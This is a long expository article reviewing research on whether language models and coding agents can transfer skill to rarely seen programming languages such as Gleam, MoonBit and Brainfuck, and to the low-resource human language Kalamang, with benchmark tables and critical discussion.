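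Pairing helped less with writing new programs. For models with seven billion weights, the average score on a benchmark covering five of the languages rose from 32.5% to 33.8%. The whole gain came from Java, which rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2%. Java's starting score was again far below the others, so pairing may have fixed a problem specific to Java in these experiments.

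### Does variety help with languages left out of training?

A stronger claim is that training on many languages prepares a model for one it hasn't seen. Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, tested this with a model that reads a program and predicts how much memory it will use. They trained it each time on 437,000 programs from one, two, four or six languages, plus a small constant set in Go, Haskell and Rust, and tested it on eight other languages, including Fortran, Kotlin and Perl.

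The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts programs in the right order of memory use and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

| Languages making up the 437,000 programs | Average score on eight unseen languages |
|---|---|
| C++ | 0.40 |
| C++ and Python | 0.39 |
| Those two, Java and Ruby | 0.30 |
| Those four, C# and C | 0.37 |

Training mostly on C++ transferred well, giving an average score of 0.40 on languages outside the training set. Training on a wider variety of languages did not improve this. Akhauri and colleagues suggest that the model benefits more from seeing many different problems than from seeing the same problems in many languages. Their programs are all solutions to about 4,000 exercises, so adding a language often meant adding exercises the model had already seen.

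This doesn't show that variety is useless in pretraining. The part of the model that reads the code came from an existing language model, and the researchers kept its weights fixed. It had probably seen most of these languages already, so they were new only in the training for memory prediction. Predicting memory use also transfers between languages more easily than writing code does, since a model can recognise a large table in a Perl program without being able to write valid Perl. And six languages would be too few to show the benefit of variety if it appears only after many more training tasks.

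### What happens when post-training is mostly in Python

Developers often do the later stages of training on Python, because it has the most exercises with automatic tests. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, measured how well the resulting skill carries over. They gave 24 open models the same competition problems in 12 programming languages, using problems published between February and May 2025 to limit contamination. The scores are the percentage of problems that a model solved on its first attempt:

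| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 67.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 27.5 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |

According to Ivanova and colleagues, the reasoning model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had no explicit training across programming languages. It came close to GPT-OSS in Python but solved almost nothing in Rust. GPT-OSS did as well in Rust as in Python, so the gap isn't due to Rust being too hard for these problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, which also has 32 billion weights, solved nearly as many problems in Rust as in Python, though few in either, so a model of this size can write Rust.

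The skill partly carried over. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 44% of the problems in C++ and 41% in Java, but only about 11% in JavaScript. A likely reason is that people mostly enter programming competitions in C++, Java and Python, so pretraining would have included more solutions to this kind of problem in those languages. Similarity between languages can't explain the order, because JavaScript is in many ways closer to Python than C++ or Java is.

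Some of the low scores may have little to do with programming skill. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 29% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6% in JavaScript, although anyone who can write TypeScript can write JavaScript. It probably failed at something like reading the input or formatting the answer. The same could be true of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B in its worst languages, in which case a little training in them might raise its scores a lot.

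Narrow training doesn't always have this effect. *SynthCoder* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to fill in missing code in six languages, not including C#. The model's C# score still rose from 61.5% to 64.2% on a benchmark that requires an exact match with the original code. This was a larger gain than in Java, Python or TypeScript, which were in the training set. The model already knew C#, and the fine-tuning probably taught it how to complete code, such as where to stop, which applies equally in any language.

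How much a model's training language matters can also depend on the tools the model uses. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained three models with under two billion weights to find the files in a software project that a bug report concerns. They fine-tuned one version of each model on Python projects only and another on the same number of examples from eight languages, then tested both on the seven languages other than Python.

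Some models searched with grep, a standard tool that finds exact text or patterns. Training only on Python lowered their scores by 14.90 points on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed files and wrong ones. Other models used colgrep, which takes a description in ordinary English and returns code with a similar meaning. Python-only training lowered their scores by only 2.13 points.

A model using grep to find the code behind "users get logged out too early" has to guess what the programmer named the setting, and naming habits differ between programming languages. With colgrep, it can search for "how long a login lasts" whatever language the code is in. But colgrep contains a small model that has learned to match English with code in many languages, so the search still requires knowledge of Java and Go, which the harness supplies.

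### What languages share inside a model

Colgrep works because an English description and a piece of Java can have the same meaning. Several studies have found that large language models rely on similar shared meanings internally. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next, and researchers can inspect or change those results.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined which word Meta's Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When it translated a French word into Chinese, the middle layers often favoured the English word, and the Chinese word took over only near the end. The researchers prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because English dominated the training data, though the model may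 instead be translating by way of English.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to arithmetic, code, images and sound. It proposes that models map inputs with similar meanings to similar internal states, even when the inputs take different forms. In its experiments, using English text to change those states had predictable effects on how the models handled other kinds of input.

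Researchers at Anthropic followed one example through a whole model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To follow the computation, they approximated the model's activity with *features*, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a concept or a language. In French, the process runs roughly like this:

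1. The prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est* enters as tokens. Early layers respond to the particular French words and register that the text is in French.
2. In the middle layers, "petit" activates features for smallness, and "contraire" activates features for opposites. Many of the same features are active when the question is in English or Chinese.
3. Together, these activate features for largeness, which also belong to no single language.
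4. In the late layers, the largeness features combine with those that register French, and the model produces "grand".

The researchers then changed individual steps. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model produced a word similar to "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced smallness with heat, it produced a word for cold. Changing the features that register the language made it answer in a different language. These experiments show that the model uses the shared features to answer, but they give only an approximate account of how it does one short task. English also had an advantage here, because the shared features were connected more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

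Programming languages follow a similar pattern. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied two Llama-based models translating between programming languages. The middle layers favoured English words and common programming keywords. The parts of the network that responded to only one programming language were mostly near the output. The researchers could not identify such parts for languages that resembled many others.

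Shared concepts would explain several of the results above. A model that stores the idea of an opposite once doesn't need four times the weights for four times the languages. A model could translate Java into Go without having seen examples of that translation, because it connects both languages to the same idea of what the program does. Shared concepts are also consistent with the benefit of a shared script, which would make it easier for the model to turn words into concepts at the start and concepts back into words at the end.

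### New words and new rules

If this account is right, new vocabulary for a known idea should be easy to learn. For example, once a model has connected another language's word for "small" to its concept of smallness, it can use what it has already learned about opposites and comparisons. Much the same applies to a new programming language that uses `repeat` where Python uses `for`, because the model has already learned what a loop does and when a program needs one.

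Unfamiliar rules are harder to learn, because the model may have no existing concept that fits them. Turkish speakers, for example, usually choose a past-tense verb ending that shows whether they witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. A model trained on English can represent that difference, since English speakers can say "apparently". But English gives it no practice in making the choice whenever the grammar requires it.

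Rust has a comparable rule for programs. Each value has a single owner, and if one part of a program passes certain values to another, the compiler won't let the first part use them again. Python has no such rule, so a model that can sort a list correctly in Python can still write Rust that doesn't compile. It has to learn the rule from Rust itself, either in training or from the prompt. For newer languages such as Gleam and MoonBit, researchers have tried to make up for the missing training with further pretraining.

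## Can a model program in a language it has hardly seen?

Gleam and MoonBit suit this question because they are new but otherwise mostly conventional programming languages. Before March 2024, GitHub had only 560 public repositories in Gleam and seven in MoonBit.

### New languages with ordinary designs

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, published in June 2026, translated three sets of programming problems into both languages and tested four models on them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and the 32-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. The models were already old by then. Training data ends in October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and in March 2024 for Qwen 2.5 Coder. Alibaba has not published a date for Qwen 3.

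Each problem consists of a description and the first line of a function, and the model writes the rest. It gets one attempt, with no compiler, and the answer counts only if it passes every test. The hardest set, McEval-Hard, has 227 problems:

| Languages | Lowest and highest scores among the four models |
|---|---|
| Python, Java | 59% to 89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 27% to 84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 0% to 1% |

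Scores in Gleam and MoonBit reached 20% on the easier sets, but some of those problems hardly test the language. In one, the model has to compute the volume of a cube in MoonBit. The prompt supplies the function's first line, and the remaining line, `return l * l * l`, would also work in Java.

Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning the program broke the language's grammar and could not run. They made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the older languages, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, although the share was about 30% in Java. The models could solve many of these problems in Python, so they probably had a workable method but lacked the syntax to express it.

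The amount of public code only partly explains how well models do in less common languages. R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, yet three of the four models did better in Lua on the hard problems. The researchers suggest that Lua benefits from being more like Python, and note that earlier studies also linked good results in a less common language to its similarity to a popular one.

### Teaching a model Gleam and MoonBit

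The researchers first tried to teach the languages through the prompt. For each problem, they searched a collection of real functions for the five most similar and showed them to the model. With these examples, o3-mini's score in MoonBit rose from 7% to 39% on HumanEval, one of the easier sets, and from 1% to 12% on the hard problems. Gleam was more difficult, and GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 15% on HumanEval but stayed at about 1% on the hard problems. Passages from the official documentation usually helped a little less than examples did.

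Training on Gleam and MoonBit code worked better. The researchers collected nearly all the recent code in both languages that they could find on GitHub, removed files that overlapped with the test problems, and used the rest for fine-tuning and further pretraining. Fine-tuning requires functions paired with descriptions, and few functions come with one. Further pretraining only requires text to predict, so it could also use whole files and documentation. It therefore had 28 million tokens of Gleam, compared with 4 million for fine-tuning, and 14 million tokens of MoonBit, compared with half a million.

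Further pretraining has a drawback, which is that it can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Developers usually release a model in two versions, a *base* model that has only been through pretraining and an *instruct* model that has had post-training as well. The researchers therefore gave the extra pretraining to the base model, then added the effect of post-training by arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base, trained on Gleam}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

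Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Suppose post-training raised one weight by 0.06, from 0.50 in the base model to 0.56 in the instruct model. If further pretraining on Gleam lowers the same weight from 0.50 to 0.47, the new model gets 0.47 + 0.06 = 0.53. Repeating this for all 32 billion weights takes almost no compute compared with training. The method requires the versions to have the same architecture, and it assumes that the two changes do not interfere much.

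These are the scores of Qwen 2.5 Coder on the hard problems:

| Version of the model | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model as released | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Instruct model, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Base model, further pretrained | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the weight difference added | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The instruct model as released scores 31.6% in Haskell, 33.0% in Racket and 70.6% in Python on the same problems. Five passes over 14 million tokens therefore raised its MoonBit score to about the same level as its Haskell and Racket scores. That is very little text for a language model, and a model trained on nothing else would almost certainly produce no working programs. Most of the skill must have come from what the model had already learned about other languages, which is strong evidence of transfer.

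Adding the weight difference also showed that the models had learned more Gleam than their scores suggested. It raised the eight-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 from 4.4% to 22.3% on the hard Gleam problems. The weight difference comes from general post-training, which is unlikely to have included much Gleam, so it probably helped the model understand the problems and apply knowledge already in its weights.

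Further pretraining improved performance in MoonBit more than in Gleam, with half as much text for MoonBit. One possible reason is that MoonBit's functions look much like Rust's. Gleam has no loops, so programmers repeat a step by writing a function that calls itself. A model that usually writes Python therefore has to change its method as well as its syntax.

This result is encouraging for a company with a private language, although a model that solves a third of hard problems still needs supervision. It is less useful as a guide to current models, because by July 2025 both languages had at least five times as many repositories as in early 2024, and models released since then have probably trained on many of them. The same problems would no longer test those models on languages they have hardly seen.

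### Esoteric languages without tools

Esoteric languages should remain unfamiliar for longer, because few people write in them and developers have little commercial reason to train models on them. Sharma and Chopra chose five for EsoLang-Bench, which they released in March 2026: Brainfuck, Whitespace, Befunge-98, Shakespeare and Unlambda. In Befunge-98, commands sit on a grid, and execution can move up, down, left or right. Shakespeare programs are written as plays in which characters change each other's values through compliments and insults. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.

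The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The easy tier includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. All 80 are routine in a familiar language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, and the two other models tested in those languages missed only one in each.

In the esoteric languages, the best scores without agent tools were 11.2% in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. The models solved no problem above the easy tier. The prompt always included a short manual for the language, and the best scores came when the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing how it had failed each test.

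It is not entirely clear which models produced these scores, because the March version of the paper attributes the best results to GPT-5.2 and a May revision attributes the same figures to GPT-5.4.

A short program shows why Brainfuck is so awkward. The language works on a row of numbered cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer to the current cell. One model's first attempt at adding two integers was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which does the following with the input "5 7":

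| Command | Effect | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Read one character, "5", and store its code, 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>` | Move the pointer to cell 1 | 53 | 0 |
| `,` | Read the next character, a space, and store its code, 32 | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]` | Until cell 1 is zero: move left, add 1, move right, subtract 1 | 85 | 0 |
| `<` | Move the pointer to cell 0 | 85 | 0 |
| `.` | Print the character with code 85, which is "U" | 85 | 0 |

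The loop adds the two cells correctly, but the program treats characters as numbers and never reads the 7. A correct program has to skip the space, convert each character into a number, add the numbers, split 12 into its digits and convert those back into characters. To pass all six tests, which one line of Python can do, it also has to handle negative numbers and sums such as 1,000 that don't fit in a cell.

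Sharma and Chopra found that in about 84% of the Brainfuck errors, the program ran but gave the wrong output, which is the reverse of the pattern in Gleam. Brainfuck has so little grammar that nearly any string with matching brackets is a valid program. The models could describe its commands but could not build much from them.

### Did examples fail to help?

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, which is not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model learned in pretraining, so they help little when the model learned almost nothing about the language.

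That fits the results, but the test was weak. Every problem in a language came with the same three examples, whereas the MoonBit examples that helped o3-mini so much were the five closest matches from thousands of functions. The Brainfuck examples were also programs for three of the 80 test problems. If the models saw them when attempting those same problems, they could have scored 3.8% by copying, and no model given examples scored higher than that in Brainfuck. Even the prompt without these examples contained some sample code, so the test measured only the effect of adding a few more samples.

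### Are these languages simply hard?

The low scores may be due to the difficult design of these languages rather than a lack of training data. A good programmer who had read a page about Brainfuck would also struggle to sort a list in it, especially with no way to run the program. The researchers did not test a group of programmers, but one researcher wrote solutions to most of the problems using the manual given to the models, which shows that the manual contains enough information. However, that researcher could run each program and fix it as often as necessary.

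In an appendix to the revised paper, Sharma and Chopra answer that difficulty alone does not usually reduce leading models to single digits. They give four kinds of evidence:

- AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- They have found new mathematical results and faster algorithms.
- Models do well in Rust and other less common languages, where the problems are the same as in Python.
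- On one reasoning task that can be made steadily longer, scores fall gradually as the task grows, with no sudden drop to zero.

The first two points do not answer the objection. Olympiad problems are hard, but a model can work on them in ordinary mathematical language or in a proof language made for the purpose, rather than in a language with only eight symbols and no names. The point about Rust is more relevant, but Rust's designers wanted people to use it. The gradual decline shows only that one kind of difficulty does not cause a sudden drop.

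Gleam is better evidence for their view. Its design is ordinary, but models still scored close to zero on hard problems, so a lack of training data can cause a collapse even when the language's design isn't strange. We can't infer from this how much each factor contributes in Brainfuck, because the Gleam tests used older models and different problems, and EsoLang-Bench has no equivalent of the further training that raised scores in Gleam.

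Sharma and Chopra also argue that scarce training data explains the models' score of zero in Whitespace. They confirmed that the models' tokens can represent the language's spaces, tabs and line breaks correctly, and found that the models kept adding visible text even when told not to. Sharma's later experiments with tools make it doubtful that Whitespace itself was too hard for the models.

### The same problems with an interpreter

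An *agent* is a model whose harness lets it take many actions in a row, such as editing files and running programs. The original benchmark paper included a small test of two agents that could run their code with an interpreter. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the model Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. These were the paper's highest scores for Brainfuck, but they were still very low.

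In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, returned to the same problems with newer agents and a more generous setup. Much more changed than the presence of an interpreter:

| | Earlier tests without agents | June 2026 agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow |
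| Running code | None, or after each of up to five revisions | Unlimited runs |
| Final answers | One program | Up to three submissions |
| Information about failed tests | None, or the inputs and correct outputs | Only the number of tests passed |
| Memory between problems | None | Files stay available for all 80 problems |
| Other languages | The model can only submit code in the esoteric language | The agent can write and run Python |

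The models differed as well. The agent study included Anthropic's Claude models, which the tests without agents did not. The percentages below are for the first of three sessions, and Sharma and colleagues report that the other two gave the same ordering:

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
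| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

If the labels in the revised benchmark paper are right, GPT-5.4 scored about 5% on these four languages in its best setup without agent tools, and 99.7% with them. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because OpenAI released it on March 5, 2026, the same month the benchmark appeared. Its training data surely included some Brainfuck, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

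Results for Whitespace changed the most. No model had previously produced a working program in it, but this time even Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems. Whitespace is written in invisible characters, but it is otherwise a fairly plain language that moves numbers on and off a stack. An agent can get around the notation by writing a few lines of Python to output the right spaces and tabs. The earlier scores of zero therefore reflected trouble typing the language at least as much as trouble understanding it.

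An interpreter alone was not enough. All six agents had one, and three still solved less than 7% of the Brainfuck problems. Sharma and colleagues also limited the number of runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30. With more runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom however many runs it had, perhaps because it could not work out from the error messages what to change.

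### A wide spread between similar models

The same six models score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known test that uses real bug reports from Python projects. That is a spread of 6.6 points, compared with 88.4 points in the esoteric languages.

Some of this contrast comes from the choice of tests and how they were run. The SWE-Bench figures combine developers' own results with those of an outside evaluator, which used a different harness. In the esoteric languages, the models ran at different reasoning settings, and the run described as Kimi K2.5 seems to have used Kimi K2 Thinking. The six models' scores are further apart on other familiar benchmarks, by 33 points on one test of work in a computer terminal and 44 on a set of competition problems.

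The order of the models changes as well as the spread of their scores. On the competition problems, Kimi scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%. In the esoteric languages, Kimi averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. Two models can be equally good at programming in familiar languages and differ enormously in unfamiliar ones, so a high score in Python is a poor predictor of how well a model will do in an unfamiliar language. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one would lead us to expect this.

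### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The logs show that the best agents often succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by writing a Python program to generate the code, instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python when something went wrong. The prompt contained no hint of this method, which Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*.

The benefit is easy to see from the loop `[<+>-]` in the earlier example. It only works if the pointer starts on cell 1 and the total belongs in the cell immediately to the left. In a long program, the writer has to remember where the pointer is at every step, and one misplaced arrow spoils everything after it. A Python function can do the remembering instead. A simple one might look like this:

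```python
def add(source, target):
    return goto(source) + "[" + goto(target) + "+" + goto(source) + "-]"
```

Here `goto` tracks the pointer and returns the arrows needed to reach a cell. With the pointer on cell 1, `add(1, 0)` returns `[<+>-]`. If the cells are further apart, it returns a longer loop that also works. Once the agent has functions for reading a number, adding and printing, it can reuse them in the remaining problems.

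When asked to add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then switched to writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests.

To test whether the method caused the success, the researchers reran the two best agents without allowing them to use it. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 of 80 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. The choice of Python mattered less. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. In Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

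The restricted scores are still much higher than the earlier ones. Since the easy tier has only 20 problems, each agent must have solved at least seven harder ones by writing Brainfuck directly, which no model had done in the original tests. Better models, more runs or the chance to keep notes could each explain the improvement.

The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare because, according to Sharma and colleagues, the agents already solved problems in those languages without a generator. This is puzzling for Whitespace, since they write in an appendix that its programs must come from a script because ordinary editing tools corrupt them. The agents may have used a script only to type the characters. The case for metaprogramming is therefore strong in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 but unclear in Whitespace.

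### Advice and ready-made code

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by adding advice to the prompt: write a generator, build reusable parts, check them locally, and fix the generator instead of its output. In a further test, they also supplied a small code library, drawn mainly from what Opus 4.6 had written. It included tools for assigning cells, doing arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to any of the problems. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

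| Agent's model | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Results in Befunge-98 were similar for GPT-5.4 mini, which went from solving 11 to 15 with advice and 64 with the library. Sonnet 4.6 started at 64 and reached 78.

Sonnet 4.6 evidently knew the method, since it could combine the parts once they existed, even though it could not build them. The library handled reading and printing numbers, which is most of the work in many of these problems, so the result does not show that Sonnet 4.6 learned Brainfuck from it. The experiment shows more clearly that a capable model may fail in an unfamiliar language only because it lacks a few tools, which another model can write once and share.

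The best agents did this for themselves during a session, which is a kind of learning, with their files serving as memory. Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much generated text as Sonnet 4.6. It found a reusable approach earlier, so later problems took less work.

### Does translating count as learning the language?

One could object that an agent that writes Python and converts it to Brainfuck has avoided learning Brainfuck. On this view, the 99% score mostly measures skill in Python, which is common in the training data, and the scores of 27 and 29 under the ban are the real measure of skill in Brainfuck. The idea of a generator may not be original either, since programmers have published many tools that convert other languages into Brainfuck and the models could have read about them.

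But the agent has to know what the eight commands do to write the generator. If it is wrong about when a loop stops, every program it generates will be wrong too. Human programmers work in a similar way. Few of them write the instructions that a processor runs, and those who need to produce them write a compiler. It would be odd to say that someone who wrote a compiler doesn't know the language it translates programs into.

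The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate knowing a language's rules from being fluent in it. Brainfuck's rules fit on one page. It is hard to use because the programmer must keep track of hundreds or thousands of small steps, and a generator removes that difficulty. The agents learned the rules, or already knew them, and used a generator to avoid needing fluency. They adapted, but more to an awkward tool than to unfamiliar ideas.

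This also suggests that an agent would gain little by writing Python to produce Gleam. Gleam has type rules and far more grammar than Brainfuck, and a generator would have to get all of it right. A compiler would probably help a lot, because most of the failures in Gleam were syntax errors, and a compiler reports where those are. The agent study covered only esoteric languages, so it did not test either prediction.

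The purpose of the program also matters. Someone who only needs a correct result has no reason to care how the agent produced the code. But a company that wants staff to maintain programs in its own language would have little use for a generated program that takes 24,500 characters to add two numbers.

### A language that nobody has published

All these languages have public manuals and at least some public code, so we can never be certain how much a model knew beforehand. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) removes most of that doubt by using an esoteric language that its creator invented and has kept private. The language has 22 characters, ten of which are digits. It can do arithmetic, repeat steps and print text, but it has no "if" statement, so programs have to achieve the same effect another way.

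The model gets a list of the language's symbols, one sample program with its output, and a problem, but no manual. In one case, the sample prints the powers of two, and the model has to print the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The sample shows what a loop looks like, but the model has to discover how to store two numbers and add them. It does this by running programs of up to 20 lines and studying the output, with at most 50 attempts.

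There are six tasks of increasing difficulty, each in five versions. A correct program on the first attempt earns 100 points, and each further attempt lowers the score by two points. The final score is the average over all 30 problems. CaseysEvals also checks that a successful program calculates its answer rather than printing numbers the model worked out itself.

In 2025, nine of the first 16 models tested solved exactly one sixth of the problems. A model would get that score by solving only the five versions of the easiest task, which requires no knowledge of the language. If the nine models did this, more than half of those tested learned nothing useful in up to 50 attempts. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came later, and their results in Brainfuck are so much better than those of earlier models that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how such models would do here.

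Of these designs, EsoBench best rules out the possibility that the model has seen the language in training. The model also can't fall back on writing a Python program to generate the code, because it can run only the private language's interpreter. But because the language is secret, outsiders can't check how closely it resembles published ones or how hard people find it. Its design is also strange as well as unfamiliar, and either property could explain a low score, as with Brainfuck. A private language with a more ordinary design, like Gleam's, would isolate the effect of unfamiliarity and wouldn't go out of date as new code appears online.

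## Can a model learn a human language from a grammar book?

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. But a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it, and a whole book now fits in a language model's prompt. This makes Kalamang a good test of whether a model can learn a human language within one session.

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around it, *Machine Translation from One Book*. A model has to translate between English and Kalamang using the grammar, a bilingual word list and a set of translated sentences, 375 pairs according to *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper on long prompts. The grammar itself contains both explanations and examples. Here is part of one example, with the linguist's word-by-word notes, known as a gloss:

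| Kalamang | bal | se | sor-at | na |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | already | fish (object) | eat |

It means "The dog ate the fish." The book also explains rules, such as the ending *-at* marking the object. A reader could learn this rule from the explanation or work it out from enough examples.

The benchmark measures translations with chrF, which compares them with a reference translation character by character. It splits both into every run of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Precision, P, is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that the model produced. Both are averages over the six lengths:

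$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Suppose a model looks up the right words but keeps the English order and leaves off the object ending. Its translation is *bal se na sor*, which has a P of 0.46 and an R of 0.37 and so scores about 38. A translation can therefore get a fair score with the right words but the wrong grammar. A variant called chrF++ also counts matching words and pairs of words, so it is more sensitive to word order.

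For a human comparison, one of the benchmark's creators studied the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, with the materials at hand. He scored 57.0 translating into Kalamang, and the best model scored 45.8 (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025, *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*). In 2024 Google reported 59.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole book in its prompt.

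That lead over the human is too small to mean much. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it scored 58.2 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

### Explanations or examples?

Gemini's score seemed to show that a model can read a grammar and apply it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested this by taking the book apart. They separated the example sentences and word translations, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the explanations. Then they gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores are in chrF++, so they are not directly comparable with the ones above:

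| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples and word translations | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

When translating into English, the model did as well with the examples as with the whole book. The explanations raised its scores by 12 to 15 points compared with no materials, but a bare word list raised them more.

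The whole book did score 3.6 points higher than its example sentences alone when translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations mention some Kalamang words that the examples lack. Across their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond that. The lead also shrank to 0.7 points when they tidied up the example sentences and included the glosses. This is stronger evidence than the link between vocabulary and score, since prompts that cover more words often contain more example sentences too.

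If a model learns mostly from the book's examples, it should be able to learn from them without a long prompt. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. NLLB then scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English, where Gemini's much stronger English gave it an advantage.

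They got similar results in Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. In Guarani, the whole grammar book made translation worse. Gemini scored 26.6 without any materials, 25.8 with the book's examples and 22.2 with the whole book.

Translation may be the wrong task for a grammar, so Aycock and colleagues tried two others: telling a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words rearranged, and writing glosses. They also replaced the book's explanations with standardised statements about features such as word order and verb tenses, taken from a database that linguists maintain.

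Combining these statements with the book's examples gave the best results overall. The model was up to 3 percentage points better at picking out real sentences than with the examples alone. In glossing, it labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The gains over the examples alone are small, and the glossing test had only 97 sentences, so this is weak evidence that grammatical information helped. The larger gap between the combination and the whole book is better evidence that a long book is a poor way to supply that information.

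The simplest interpretation is that Gemini was better at matching patterns in the examples than at applying stated rules. Aycock and colleagues recommend that people building a translation system for a small language collect translated sentences rather than write more grammatical description.

### A test on Kanuri

About 9.7 million people speak Kanuri, mainly in Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, but there is little of it online. Shaw and colleagues suspected that a grammar might help most when the sentences to translate were unlike the book's examples. They wrote 1,000 sentences around dictionary words and another 1,000 around humanitarian terms, such as "unsanitary", and had native speakers translate them. GPT-4.1 then translated samples from both sets, using a dictionary or glossary and either a 373-page grammar or just the 2,001 example sentences from it.

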